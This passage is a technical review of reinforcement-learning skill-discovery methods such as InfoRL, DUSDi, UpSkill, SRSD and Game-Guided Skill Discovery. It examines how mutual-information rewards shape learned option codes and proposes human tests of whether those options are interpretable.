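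The discriminator's capacity, roughly the complexity of the patterns it can learn, limits how finely training can divide the behaviour. In early experiments, Achiam and colleagues came to suspect that a discriminator with more capacity would more easily overfit to "undetectably-small differences in trajectories". If so, a better discriminator could distinguish more behaviours that look the same to people.

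A weaker discriminator would force the agent to produce differences that are easier for that network to detect, but these may not be the differences people notice, so the options would not necessarily be interpretable. VALOR limits its discriminator in this way by giving it only 11 observations. This rules out fast jitter as a signal, but the toddler could still learn movements that the researchers found bizarre.

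Achiam and colleagues conclude that agents in complex environments will find trivial ways to signal their codes, such as packing all of them into a narrow part of the state space. They consider it a key challenge to build discriminators that separate trajectories in line with "human intuition about meaningful differences". Later work on searching for varied solutions has tried to learn such differences from people. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) trains a description of behaviour to match human preferences, and *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) tests how accurately its learned measure predicts human judgements kept out of training. Researchers could test VALOR's discriminator the same way, by asking people which of two trajectories looks more like a third and counting how often the discriminator matches their answers.

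## InfoRL and UpSkill: codes for different ways of doing one task

Achiam and colleagues' toddler had no task, so nothing in its training favoured crawling over flailing. InfoRL, which trains simulated robots, and UpSkill, which trains language models, add an information reward to an ordinary task reward. The task reward discourages useless behaviour, so each code should come to represent a different way of succeeding.

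### Guessing the code from a state and an action

Hayat, Singh and Namboodiri (2019) claim interpretability in *InfoRL*'s subtitle, which begins "Interpretable Reinforcement Learning". They hope that going through an agent's options will help people understand how to do a task.

The policy receives the state s and a code c. A second network, Q′(s,a), guesses the code from the state and the action the policy has just chosen. At each step the agent earns

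r = R_environment(s,a) + λ R_posterior(Q′(s,a), c),

where the second term rewards an accurate guess and λ sets its weight. The network Q′ learns by minimising the squared error between its guess and the true code. For a continuous code, this is the usual lower bound in another form. If a discriminator outputs a normal distribution centred on its guess, with a fixed variance σ², then

log q(c|s,a) = −(c − Q′(s,a))² / 2σ² + constant.

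Like InfoGAIL, InfoRL guesses from single state-action pairs, so the agent can earn the reward at every step and not just once per run.

adInfoHRL only sorts state-action pairs, but InfoRL pays the policy for being recognisable. The agent could therefore signal its code through torques too small for anyone to notice. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare the codes with something visible, as Hayat and colleagues did.

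### Directions, speeds and goals

They altered standard environments so that each task had several equally good solutions.

| Robot | Original reward | Altered reward | Code | Compared with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Speed in one direction | Speed in any direction, while moving away from the origin | Continuous, 0 to 1 | Direction of travel, 10 runs per value |
| Walker2d and a humanoid | Forward speed | One point per step for moving forward by more than a threshold | Continuous, 0 to 1 | Speed, 10 runs per value |
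| Robot arm | Closeness to one goal | Equal rewards for two, three or four goals | One value per goal | Goal near which the run ended, 100 runs per value |

Ant's direction and the two walking robots' speeds varied with the code. The plots cover 31 code values from −0.25 to 1.25, ten of them outside the training range. Someone could use the direction plot to find the code for a direction they wanted. Hayat and colleagues also plotted Ant's path as the code rose by 0.05 every 50 steps.

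For the robot arm, the paper gives confusion matrices that show how often each code (row) led to each goal (column). It concludes that the codes clearly separate the goals.

### Why known factors are better evidence than clips

These plots cover every discrete code, or evenly spaced values of a continuous one, so nobody can pick only the clearest options. Repeated runs show whether a code produces the same behavior each time. The researchers also chose the factor before training and measured it in the simulator, whereas a caption written afterwards can fit whatever the robot did.

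A confusion matrix also measures something that discriminator accuracy misses. Let F be the goal the arm reaches. F depends only on the trajectory τ, so

I(F;Z) ≤ I(τ;Z) ≤ H(Z).

Suppose there are four goals, and each code leads to its own goal in 85 runs out of 100 and to each of the others in five. Then I(F;Z) is 1.386 − 0.588 = 0.799 nats, so describing each code by its goal captures 58% of the information the code could carry. If every run reached its code's goal, the code would identify the goal exactly. A discriminator that relied on tiny torques could also reach 1.386 nats, but I(F;Z) would be zero if the goal were unrelated to the code.

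The evidence is still limited, because each altered reward left one obvious factor free to vary. Ant still earned more by moving fast, so the natural factor was direction. The walking robots still had to go forward, so they could vary their speed. The arm had exactly as many codes as goals. As with InfoGAIL's driving styles, the researchers set up a division they could name and then checked that the method found it.

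A harder test would give the arm six codes for four goals. Some codes would have to share a goal, and might differ in the arm's route, in its posture or not at all. Another test would let Ant vary both direction and speed but give it only one continuous code. Training could then tie both to that code, so that Ant sped up as it turned north, and a plot of direction or speed alone would not explain the code. Hayat and colleagues also show no results without the information reward, so it is unclear how much of the variety came from that reward.

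### One part of the code for each part of the state

Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested codes against several factors at once. Their method, DUSDi, learns options without a task reward. They give the example of a car in which changing the code alters the speed, steering and headlights together, although a driver would want a separate control for each.

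DUSDi needs a state that someone has already divided into N factors. It splits the code into N parts, each a number from 1 to k, and maximises

Σᵢ [I(Sᵢ;Zᵢ) − λ I(S₋ᵢ;Zᵢ)],

where Sᵢ is one factor and S₋ᵢ stands for all the others. Each part of the code should be recoverable from its own factor and not from the rest. Two discriminators per part estimate the two terms. The penalty's weight λ is only 0.1, because some factors can't change alone. A robot that moves an object with a tool also has to move the tool.

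The researchers ran the trained agents for 100,000 steps, drew a new code every 50 steps, and computed three scores between 0 and 1. Disentanglement is high when each part of the code affects only one factor. Completeness is high when only one part affects each factor. Informativeness measures how accurately the code predicts the states the agent visits. The comparison method divided the code in the same way but applied DIAYN's objective, I(S;Z), to the code as a whole.

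| Environment | Method | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, collecting ammunition and shooting | DUSDi | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.897 |
| | DIAYN's objective | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.821 |
| Ten agents and ten stations | DUSDi | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.849 |
| | DIAYN's objective | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.791 |
| Household robot | DUSDi | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| | DIAYN's objective | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.752 |

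The disentanglement score is one minus the entropy of how a part's influence is spread over the factors, scaled so that an even spread scores zero. With three factors, a score of 0.864 corresponds to about 97% of the influence falling on one factor, if the other two share the rest equally.

With DIAYN's objective, the code still predicted the agent's states fairly well, as the informativeness column shows, so the behaviour was repeatable. But the separate parts of the code had almost no meaning of their own. This result directly supports the argument that high mutual information doesn't determine how a code is organised.

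Separate controls should also be easier to learn. The household robot's code had three parts with five values each, giving 125 combinations. If the parts are independent, a person needs to learn 15 settings instead of 125 behaviours. Hu and colleagues make a similar argument about a gating policy. Theirs was better than DIAYN's at learning tasks that required controlling several things at once, but they did not test people.

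A person who knows which factor a part of the code controls must still learn what each of that part's values does, as is also true when DIAYN's discriminator receives only position. For a factor such as the joint angles, the five values might produce five postures that have no names.

### Side effects and a real robot

A low entanglement penalty doesn't guarantee that an option leaves other variables unchanged. *Focused Skill Discovery* gives the example of a robot arm near a cup of coffee. If the arm knocks over the cup under every code, the cup's state doesn't depend on the code, so the penalty is zero. A person told that a code "moves the gripper left" would still be surprised by the spill.

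The paper's own method penalises any change to the variables an option isn't meant to control. In one gridworld, DUSDi's options trampled plants while collecting resources, but the new method's options avoided the plants. In another, where the agent had to collect treasure without spreading much mud, only agents with the new method's options succeeded.

In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) used the divided code on a real four-legged robot. The user chooses factors such as position, turning rate, height and tilt, and picks DIAYN's or METRA's reward for each. The researchers set the parts of the code by hand to make the robot walk while tilting forward, or turn while crouching. They describe the behaviours as "human-interpretable". The demonstration is good evidence that people who know the factors can combine the controls, but the researchers report no study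 with other operators.

Cathomen and colleagues also found that when the agent kept one code for a whole training episode, it tended to lock in to its first behaviour, and changing the code later did not steer it. They suspect that the agent was inferring its code from its own state and ignoring the input. Drawing new codes during each episode fixed this. A discriminator might not reveal the problem, because every behaviour still matches the code the episode started with.

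Training the robot with mirrored copies of its experience made it turn equally in both directions, which the researchers considered more interpretable. But the factors trained with METRA's reward often scored lower, and those trained with DIAYN's scored about the same. *SUSD* (Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) also combines a divided state with rewards for distance.

### UpSkill: one question, five attempts

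*UpSkill*, published in February 2026 by a group that includes Eysenbach, trains language models to give varied answers to mathematics questions. When a program can check the answers, only one of several attempts has to be right, so the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Training on correctness alone tends to make the attempts similar, so extra attempts help less.

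UpSkill puts the word "Strategy" and a number from 1 to 5 before each question. It needs no discriminator, because a language model computes the probability of every token (a word or part of one) and can do so under each code. For question x, code z and answer tokens y₁, y₂, …, the information reward is

r = Σₜ log [p(yₜ|x,z,y₁…yₜ₋₁) / m(yₜ)],

where m(yₜ) is the average of the token's probability over all five codes. Tokens that are likelier under the active code than under the others raise the reward.

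This sum can exceed the mutual information it is meant to estimate. Suppose a word has probability 0.9 under the active code and 0.1 under each of the other four. Its average probability is 0.26, so it adds log(0.9/0.26) = 1.24 to the sum. A second such word brings the total to 2.48. But the two words together have probability 0.81 under the active code and 0.17 on average, so the exact figure is log(0.81/0.17) = 1.56. Mutual information with five codes can't exceed log 5 = 1.61 nats, yet in one successful run the reward averaged 8.05 near the end of training.

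The formula keeps adding reward after the code is obvious. If the model answers in Spanish under only one code, nearly every word earns a reward. A different solution method may show in only a few words, so the reward favours differences of style that run through the whole answer.

Training adds this reward to a reward for correct answers and uses group relative policy optimization, which compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. UpSkill trained small add-on networks for three models on 2,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and tested them on 500 others. The table shows the run with the highest pass@5 for each kind of training. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@5.

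| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | With the information reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 53.4%, 86.0% | 58.5%, 89.8% | 64.7%, 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 77.0%, 90.4% | 84.2%, 93.2% | 78.0%, 94.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.2%, 70.4% | 36.2%, 75.6% | 20.4%, 60.6% |

The information reward clearly helped Qwen. Llama's gain in pass@5 over the best correctness-only run was 0.8 points, or four questions, and its pass@1 was lower. The gain averaged about 3.5 points for both models across the runs that trained successfully. The smallest model got worse. The information reward raised Qwen's pass@5 to 91.2% even without any reward for correct answers.

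### Strategies or styles

Pass@5 improves when the codes succeed on different questions, so a better score doesn't show that the codes are strategies. Suppose two independent attempts each have a 60% chance of success on some question, so both fail 16% of the time. If one code has a 90% chance and the other 30%, the average is the same but both fail only 7% of the time. An English and a Spanish version of the same solution might both have a 60% chance, and then using both wouldn't improve pass@5, even though they are easy to tell apart.

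*UpSkill* proves that more mutual information guarantees a larger gain in pass@k. But the proof assumes that the more a code changes the distribution of answers, the more it changes the chance of success. That assumption fails when codes change only the style of the answers, so the theorem can't rule out such codes.

In a small arithmetic test, the codes did correspond to nameable strategies. A small network received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. Adding the information reward raised pass@5 from 79.3% to 89.7% but lowered pass@1 from 79.3% to 39.0%. The network tended to use different operations under different codes, and under one code it tried only division and remainders. Every answer consisted of a digit, an operator and another digit, so the network could not vary its style.

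Answers to word problems can be written in many ways. UpSkill describes the five codes of one Llama model as chaotic and self-referential, clean and step-by-step, narrative, very long, and, for the fifth, similar to the second. A Qwen model's codes included answers in Spanish, in Chinese and in programming syntax. Most people could name these codes, but the names would describe ways of writing. UpSkill also notes that differences between tokens tend to reflect formatting or paraphrase.

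The example answers also show this. In one question, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The model has to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. Under code 1, it divides 400 by 4, then 400 by 2, and subtracts. Under code 3, it first writes 4D = 400, where D is David's amount, which could loosely be called algebra, but it then does the same three calculations in the same order.

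In some failed runs, the model produced a different kind of gibberish under each code, so the codes were easy to distinguish but the answers were useless. The researchers tried rewarding differences in meaning, as measured by a network that turns each answer into a vector, but training became unstable.

They did not test whether readers could match codes to strategies, and they say that interpretable strategies are not the aim, since someone who wants an algebraic solution can ask for one. The codes are meant to work even when no one knows in advance which approaches suit a problem.

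### Testing whether a code keeps its strategy

In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) provide much of the test that UpSkill lacks. They built six kinds of task, each with three known methods, such as bubble, insertion and merge sort for sorting. A program reads the model's working and identifies the method. For their main measure, they draw a code for one problem, reuse it on a related problem and check whether the model uses the same method both times. If the three methods were equally common and the code had no effect, the methods would match a third of the time.

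A standard training objective reproduced the original model's answers but left the code unused or unrelated to the methods. Altabaa and Lafferty's objective gives more weight to tokens that the original model found hard to predict, where a choice of method is more likely to show. With this objective, codes kept their methods across problems. Giving more weight to the predictable tokens weakened the match between codes and methods. However, when one model learned all six tasks, the same code could stand for unrelated methods in different tasks, so a user would have to learn its meaning for each. The tasks are artificial, and Altabaa and Lafferty leave open whether the approach works for ordinary reasoning.

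With UpSkill, readers could do the program's job. Text suits this test because readers see everything the model wrote, whereas people watching a robot can't see its torques. As in the naming test for video clips, one group would describe each code's method, and a second group would match the descriptions to new answers. If all five codes were equally common, guessing would be right one time in five. The test would need questions that can reasonably be solved in more than one way, and many in GSM8K may not qualify.

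The second group should do this twice, once with the original answers and once after someone has reduced each answer to a bare list of calculations in a single language and notation. If readers were right 90% of the time with the originals and 22% with the lists, they would have been recognising the style. For comparison, prompting the untrained model to use named methods would show how well readers can do when the strategies really are different.

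## Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery and other methods that add human guidance

People can match codes to strategies after training, but they can also tell the agent which behaviours they recognise while it is still learning. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) introduces Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery (SRSD), in which a person labels the agent's behaviour at intervals during training. The labeller looks at a clip of 25 time steps and either assigns it to a category, such as running, or marks it irrelevant.

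### A code with a named part

SRSD starts from mutual information in the form H(S) − H(S|Z), with one reward for each term. The exploration reward is higher when the agent's movements differ from those it has already made. The diversity reward is higher when its movements are easy to match to its code. The labels add a third reward, for relevance:

r = r_exploration + r_diversity + w · r_relevance.

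The weight w is zero at first, because the agent must produce some behaviour before anyone can label it. After that, w is the share of the label budget used so far. With a budget of 1,400 labels, w reaches 0.5 after 700.

To compute the relevance reward, SRSD trains a predictor on the labels. This network gives each state-action pair a score for every category, including "irrelevant", and converts the scores into probabilities. Part of the latent code also names a category. For the simulated robots the code has 32 numbers, and the last four say which of four categories the agent should perform: one of them is 1 and the rest are 0. The other 28 are random and allow for variation within the category. At each step,

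r_relevance = log p(c|s,a),

where c is the category named in the code. If the code names running and the predictor gives running a probability of 0.9, the reward is −0.11. If the predictor gives it 0.05, the reward is −3.00. Because the code names each category in turn, the agent can't do well by learning only the easiest one.

This reward has the same form as DIAYN's log q(z|s). The variational lower bound holds for any classifier, so raising the relevance reward also raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the named category and the agent's state-action pairs. DIAYN's codes are interchangeable, but SRSD's classifier learns from human labels, so an agent that jumped whenever its code specified running would lose reward. People set the meaning of the last four numbers before the agent learns to use them, but they have not named anything that the other 28 control.

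### Why labels and not preferences

*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) introduced an earlier method by the same group that uses preferences, in which a person sees two clips and picks the better one. This works well when there is a single goal, such as safety. With several categories, such as running and jumping, a person can't say which clip is better without knowing which category to judge by.

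The 2026 paper turns this into a proposition. Let p be the probability that a random clip is irrelevant, and let n relevant categories share the remaining clips equally. A label is informative whenever the clip is relevant, which has probability 1 − p however many categories there are. For a preference, the researchers first select a category. They count the comparison as informative if the first clip belongs to that category and the second doesn't, which has probability

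q(1 − q), where q = (1 − p)/n.

The table applies these formulas to 1,400 questions when half of all clips are irrelevant and the preference questions cover the categories equally.

| Relevant categories | Informative labels | Informative preferences | Informative labels per category | Informative preferences per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 10.9% | 175 | 38 |
| 16 | 50% | 3.0% | 44 | 3 |

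Quadrupling the number of categories leaves a quarter as many labels for each, but less than a tenth as many informative preferences. The proof somewhat undercounts informative preferences, because a comparison would be just as informative with the clips in the opposite order. Counting both orders doubles the preference figures but doesn't change the trend. Preferences can also show which of two clips of running is better, whereas both clips get the same label.

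### What the simulated labels show

In the main experiments, a program labelled the clips. It computed the reward each clip would earn on several known tasks and picked the task with the highest reward relative to a threshold. It then gave the clip that task's label with a probability that rose with the reward, and otherwise marked the clip irrelevant. For example, a clip that earned half the threshold for hopping, and a smaller fraction of the threshold for every other task, had a 50% chance of being labelled "hopping".

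The first test used a point moving around a circular room divided into 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 sectors, with travel to each sector as a category. The researchers drew 1,000 options from each trained agent. With labels, the options covered all the sectors fairly evenly. With preferences, coverage became clearly worse when there were four or more sectors, as the proposition would suggest.

The second test used four simulated robots: Walker, Cheetah, Hopper and a quadruped. The categories for each robot were the four tasks of a standard benchmark, and the agent trained for two million steps with five random seeds. The researchers then fine-tuned the best options on the same tasks and estimated the probability that SRSD would beat each rival on a randomly chosen task. After fine-tuning, that probability was reliably above one half against every rival. Before fine-tuning, SRSD's lead over the preference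 method was not statistically clear. With only 40 labels, SRSD's options did better before fine-tuning than those of ComSD, an unguided method that uses the same mutual-information objective.

Only one small test used human labels, and the researchers provided them. They gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes by looking at still pictures of the point's path in the room with four sectors. The resulting options looked much like those learned from simulated labels. But the researchers' labels disagreed with the program's 30% of the time, partly because the researchers accepted paths that ended just outside a sector. People and programs may disagree more about what counts as running than about where a point went, but nobody labelled clips of the robots by hand.

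### Other sources of guidance

The preference method, Human-aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD), fits a reward model to the preferences and adds it to the reward of LSD, the distance-based method described earlier. In a room with four hazardous areas, an upper-level policy used the finished options to reach random goals. It reached 98.5% of them at an average safety cost of 6.7 with HaSD's options, and 99.5% at a cost of 12.0 with LSD's. The upper-level policy received no information about the hazards, so the lower safety cost must have come from the options themselves. HaSD still depended on other human choices. The full version of *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) reports that in a harder room, the researchers had to hide the robot's distance-sensor readings from the encoder, because with them LSD learned options that hardly moved the robot.

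A language model can replace the labeller. In *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo describes each state in a sentence. The cosine formula described earlier then gives the distance between two states, based on how much their descriptions differ in meaning. The agent is rewarded for travelling far by this measure. A robot arm trained this way moved a cube 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as with the next best method. DIAYN and another mutual-information method could not move the cube at all.

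If the cube has moved, the prompts require the language model to finish by stating the cube's x and y position; otherwise, it must state the distance between the cube and the arm. Whoever wrote the prompts had therefore already decided that the cube matters and the arm's posture doesn't, leaving the model little to decide about meaning. The rival methods received the full state without this guidance. A closer comparison would have given DIAYN's discriminator only the cube's position, much as Eysenbach and colleagues gave theirs only Ant's centre of mass.

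COLLIE, a method by Luan and colleagues, learns a "semantically coherent" latent space, meaning that states close together in it are about equally desirable to people. Successive states are usually about equally desirable, so COLLIE keeps them close together. It can then extend a few labels of "good", "neutral" or "bad" to nearby states. In one task, Ant had to explore without leaving a circular area, and the score was the number of safe floor cells it visited minus the number of unsafe ones. COLLIE scored 362.2 with 40 labels from a program and 361.4 with 40 from human labellers. METRA, which had no guidance, scored −1,247.4.

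The human labellers had instructions that described the task, so the close match shows that people can apply a stated rule to pictures of paths. It is little evidence about judgements made without a written rule. "Semantic" is also used narrowly here, to refer to whether states are desirable. If Ant walks under one code and crawls under another, both within the circle, all the states are equally desirable, so the labels give the agent no reason to keep walking and crawling apart.

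Recorded human movement provides the richest guidance. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, train an encoder on 20 motion-capture recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. The encoder learns to map all the moments of one recording to a single direction and to keep different recordings apart. A simulated humanoid then trains with DIAYN's reward, which here becomes a constant plus

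κ μ(s) · z,

where μ(s) is the direction the encoder assigns to the current state and κ is a fixed number. When z is the direction of the running clip, the agent earns most by passing through states that look like running. Directions between the recordings leave room for new behaviour. From a single recording of a sidestep to the right, the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by various amounts.

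On the same humanoid, ordinary DIAYN produced nothing that the researchers considered meaningful. The two methods share a reward formula, so the main difference is what the discriminator had learned before the agent began to explore. The reference method also starts episodes from recorded poses and practises imitation alongside discovery. The researchers explain that they did not build on METRA because a walker returns to nearly the same pose after each stride, so METRA's reward over a full stride is close to zero when the state leaves out position on the floor. The mutual-information reward was more suitable for repetitive movement.

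The five methods differ in how much people contributed.

| Method | Guidance in the main experiments | What real people did |
|---|---|---|
| SRSD | Up to 1,400 labels computed from task rewards | The researchers gave 400 labels in one navigation test |
| HaSD | Preferences computed from a reward formula | The researchers gave 1,400 preferences, used to train a model that then answered in their place |
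| Language Guided Skill Discovery | Descriptions by GPT-4 Turbo | The researchers wrote the prompts |
| COLLIE | Labels computed from a rule, usually 40 | Labellers gave 40 labels in each of five runs of one task |
| Reference Grounded Skill Discovery | 20 motion-capture recordings | People performed the motions |

### Opinion and measurement

Papers on these methods largely agree that mutual information has shortcomings. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* makes the same point as the DIAYN paper's warning, and the language-guided paper calls distinguishability a proxy for the diversity people care about. This opinion deserves weight because it comes from people who have trained many such agents and watched the results, and it fits the invariance argument. However, none of these papers measured how many of an unguided agent's options people could name, and each needed a shortcoming to justify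 its new method.

The papers mostly measure whether the agent does something people want, such as avoiding hazards or moving a cube. This is a standard of usefulness, like Božić and colleagues' use of "meaningful". When HaSD lowers the safety cost, it improves the options but doesn't necessarily make them easier to understand.

One figure from SRSD comes closer to measuring what people would recognise. When the researchers chose clips for labelling at random, only 15% of the quadruped's clips and 2% of Hopper's fell into any of the four categories. They raised the share above half for every robot by having the predictor guess each clip's category first, then choosing evenly among the clips it predicted were relevant. The random-sample figures could understate how much a person would recognise, because the labeller was a program that recognised only four tasks and called everything else irrelevant.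 For example, a person could name a clip of Hopper falling over, but the program would label it irrelevant.

Human labellers would give a better estimate if they could put each clip in a listed category, describe it in their own words, or say that they can't describe it. The number of clips they can't describe would show how much behaviour is hard to name, and the number they describe in their own words would show how much can be named but isn't on the list. This would be a small change, because SRSD's interface already lets human labellers add categories up to a set limit.

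### Scoring options with the labels that trained them

Suppose a predictor has learned from its labels that running means moving forward quickly. An agent given the code for running learns to slide along on its belly, and the predictor gives every clip a high probability of running. If a researcher then reports that 95% of the options match their category according to the predictor, the figure is accurate but almost worthless as evidence that people would agree. The agent was trained to score highly with this predictor, so a high score shows only that training worked. The test can't reveal the predictor's mistakes because it relies on the same predictor as the training.

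In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) trained a Cheetah robot from images with DoDont, an earlier method in which a classifier learns from examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. The classifier used the colour of the ground to tell normal postures from flips, and it gave high scores to flips it had not seen before. The robot flipped in more than 35% of episodes. An evaluation that used the same classifier would have missed many of those flips, but Yang and colleagues found them by counting flips separately.

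Yang and colleagues' own method, FoG, uses an image-and-text model to compare each picture with the phrases "agent flips over" and "agent stands normally", and withholds the reward if the first fits better. Among the methods that learned to travel widely, the robot flipped least often with FoG, while with METRA it flipped in over 70% of episodes. Flips are easy to check independently because a simulator can record the angle of the body. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid to be "twisted" and "stretched". No simple formula defines those postures, so a fair test would need human judges, or at least a different model from the one that guided the training.

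SRSD's robot experiments are circular in a milder way. The reward for hopping determines which clips get the label "hopping", the labels train the predictor, the predictor trains the agent, and the same reward then scores the result. This reasonably tests whether the information in 1,400 labels reaches the agent, which is not guaranteed. It can't show whether people would agree with the benchmark's definition of hopping. It also favours SRSD over the unguided methods, which had no information about the tasks during training. The comparison with HaSD is fairer, because the researchers extended HaSD to several categories and gave it feedback from the same task rewards.

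A held-out test would use new raters who had not supplied labels, and would ask them to describe clips in their own words before they saw the list of categories. The clips would come from the finished agent, with starting positions and random seeds that the labellers never saw, because an agent can drift towards behaviour that was rare when people were labelling. If a language model had guided the training, the raters would be people or a model from another developer with a differently worded prompt, since two versions of one model are likely to share mistakes. The predictor could score the same clips for comparison. If it put 95% of them in the intended category and the raters put 60% there, the gap would show how far the agent had learned to score well on the predictor without producing behaviour that the raters recognise.

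Even a good result would mostly reflect the part of the code that people named. To find out what mutual information contributes, researchers would have to ask raters to compare options within a category, such as two that both carry the code for running. Removing the diversity reward made the SRSD agent worse at its tasks, but the researchers did not check whether people could tell two running options apart. If raters could do so only when the agent had trained with the diversity reward, that reward would be partly responsible.

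The test should also compare SRSD with naming options after training. In the 20 minutes that the researchers spent on 400 labels, a person could watch each of 50 trained DIAYN options for 24 seconds, name the clear ones and discard the rest. If that left as many usable, well-named options as SRSD produces, people could name options afterwards instead of guiding training. Guidance during training would still be worthwhile for bodies like the humanoid, where an unguided agent may learn almost nothing worth naming.

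## Game-Guided Skill Discovery: people controlling an agent through its options

Labels, preferences and motion recordings all require people to say or show which behaviour they want. Rho and colleagues instead write the rules of a simple game and let the agent learn whatever helps it win. Their method, Game-Guided Skill Discovery (GGSD), produces five or six options, each assigned to a keyboard key after training. People then used the keys to steer simulated robots through tasks that were not part of the games, which directly tests steerability.

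### From a game to a keyboard

| Game | Players | How to win | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntSumo | Two four-legged robots | Push the opponent out of a square arena | 5 |
| AntFencing | Two four-legged robots | Touch the opponent's torso with a front foot | 5 |
| FrankaAirHockey | Two robot arms | Score two goals first | 5 |
| G1Boxing | Two humanoids | Do more damage with blows to the head or torso | 6 |

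The agent trains by self-play against copies of itself saved earlier in training. An upper-level policy receives the full state of the game and chooses an option every ten time steps, which is six times a second in the first three games and three times a second in boxing. Its reward comes only from the game. In AntSumo, the agent gains 20 points for a win and loses 20 for a defeat, with small rewards for approaching the opponent and pushing it towards the edge. A bonus for varied choices makes the policy less likely to rely on one or two options.

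A lower-level policy turns the chosen option into motor commands. Its reward is

r = r_game + λ log q(z|s),

where q is the discriminator and λ is between 0.005 and 0.05, depending on the game. The lower policy therefore earns more both for winning and for making its code easy to recover.

The lower policy and the discriminator receive only information about the agent's own body, such as its joint angles, speed and heading. For the walking robots, this excludes their position in the arena and everything about the opponent, so the discriminator can't reward an option for going to a particular corner. In AntSumo and G1Boxing, the discriminator doesn't receive the previous motor command either, so it can't use invisible torques to tell options apart, but it can still use small differences in posture.

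Rho and colleagues describe game rules as light guidance that takes only a few lines of code. But the boxing reward has eleven terms, including a reward for facing the opponent and penalties for moving sideways and for bending joints close to their limits. Some of the humanoid's recognisable posture probably comes from these terms rather than from the rules of boxing.

### Steering through mazes

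In the steering tests, a person replaced the upper policy, while the lower policy was unchanged. Five people took part, including two of the paper's authors. They read brief control tips, practised for at most five minutes and made five attempts at each of three tasks, choosing options in real time while viewing the scene from above.

In two of the three tasks, participants used the AntSumo options to control the four-legged robot. On average, they took 82.7 seconds to get it through a maze and 62.2 seconds to complete a task that involved pushing a cube. In the third task, they used the boxing options to walk the humanoid through a maze, which took 22.0 seconds. The average success rate was at least 84% on every task.

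At that rate, no task had more than four failures in 25 attempts. Even if all four were by the three outsiders, they would still have succeeded in at least 11 of their 15 attempts, so the result doesn't depend on the authors' familiarity with the robots. The tasks were also new to the agent, since neither game had involved walls or cubes, and the tests ran in a different physics simulator from training.

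The study is small and doesn't compare these options with random key presses, options from another method or engineer-written controls on the same tasks, so it's unclear how much of the success came from these particular options. Rho and colleagues average over all five attempts, so it's also unclear whether people did well from the start or improved.

### Playing against the agent

In a separate test, four users each played five games of AntSumo against the fully trained agent and together won two of the twenty. This result measures how well the agent plays, but it is little evidence of whether the users understood the options, because someone who knew what every key did could still lose. The agent's upper policy had trained for 70,000 updates, received the exact position and speed of both robots, and could switch options six times a second.

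### Comparison with other discovery methods

Rho and colleagues compared GGSD with DIAYN, METRA and DADS (a mutual-information method that favours options with predictable effects). They used the score described earlier, which measures how much a vision-language model's descriptions of the options differ. Averaged over three training runs, GGSD scored about twice as high as the best of the other methods on the four-legged robot and the humanoid, and 28% higher on the arm.

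For the four-legged robot, the researchers prompted the model to answer "no semantic meaning" if it couldn't identify a useful task for the behaviour. The score therefore partly measures usefulness, which favours options that an agent learned in order to win. The comparison with METRA has another weakness. The researchers tested only five of its codes, one along each axis of a five-dimensional space, and these may not represent what it learned.

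One published description also looks doubtful. According to the model, a four-legged robot trained with GGSD "performs a self-righting maneuver" and stands back up. But a fall ends both of that robot's games, so the agent could never have received any reward for getting up. A person should check the clip before the description is counted as evidence that the skill is meaningful.

People did not rate or name any of the options, and nobody tried to steer a robot with the other methods' options. The only evidence that GGSD's options are more interpretable than those of the other methods is therefore the models' descriptions and the researchers' impressions.

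### What the game does and what mutual information does

In an appendix, Rho and colleagues expand on their view that mutual information is an association mechanism: it ties behaviours to codes, while some source of guidance determines which behaviours emerge. They apply this view to five methods. In DIAYN, the behaviours come from random exploration. In the other four, they come from imitation of recorded movement, an encoder trained on reference motions, rewards for tasks such as climbing and leaping, or a game. They write that without mutual information, self-play need not produce options that a person can control one at a time.

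The first half of this view fits much of the evidence from other methods. DIAYN's options became more useful when a person chose which part of the state the discriminator received, and METRA's humanoid learned to travel only when its encoder received the velocity of the pelvis. Comparing GGSD with DIAYN also roughly tests the effect of removing the game, because DIAYN's reward has nearly the same form as GGSD's information term.

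The second half has no such test, because Rho and colleagues report no version of GGSD without the information term. Such a test would be useful because the game alone rewards the agent for making the options different. Apart from shoves that it can detect through its own movement, the lower policy gets information about the opponent only through the code. If all five options were the same, the robot would have almost no way to respond differently to an opponent on its left and one on its right, and it would lose. Setting λ to zero and leaving everything else unchanged would show how much mutual information adds.

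The discriminator term may add a good deal, because its weight is not negligible. A discriminator that guesses among five equally likely codes gives log q = −1.61 at each step, and a perfect one gives 0. In AntSumo, λ is 0.02, so the difference over a full ten-second game of 600 steps is 0.02 × 1.61 × 600 = 19.3 points before discounting, nearly as much as the reward for winning.

Menapace, Lathuilière and colleagues (2021), in *Playable Video Generation*, ran this kind of test on video rather than on an agent learning by trial and error. Their program is trained on unlabelled videos and learns a small set of numbered actions that account for the changes between frames. A user can generate new video by choosing an action at every step. Training mainly rewards accurate reconstruction of the frames, and a mutual-information term encourages the program to infer the same action from the original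 video and from its reconstruction.

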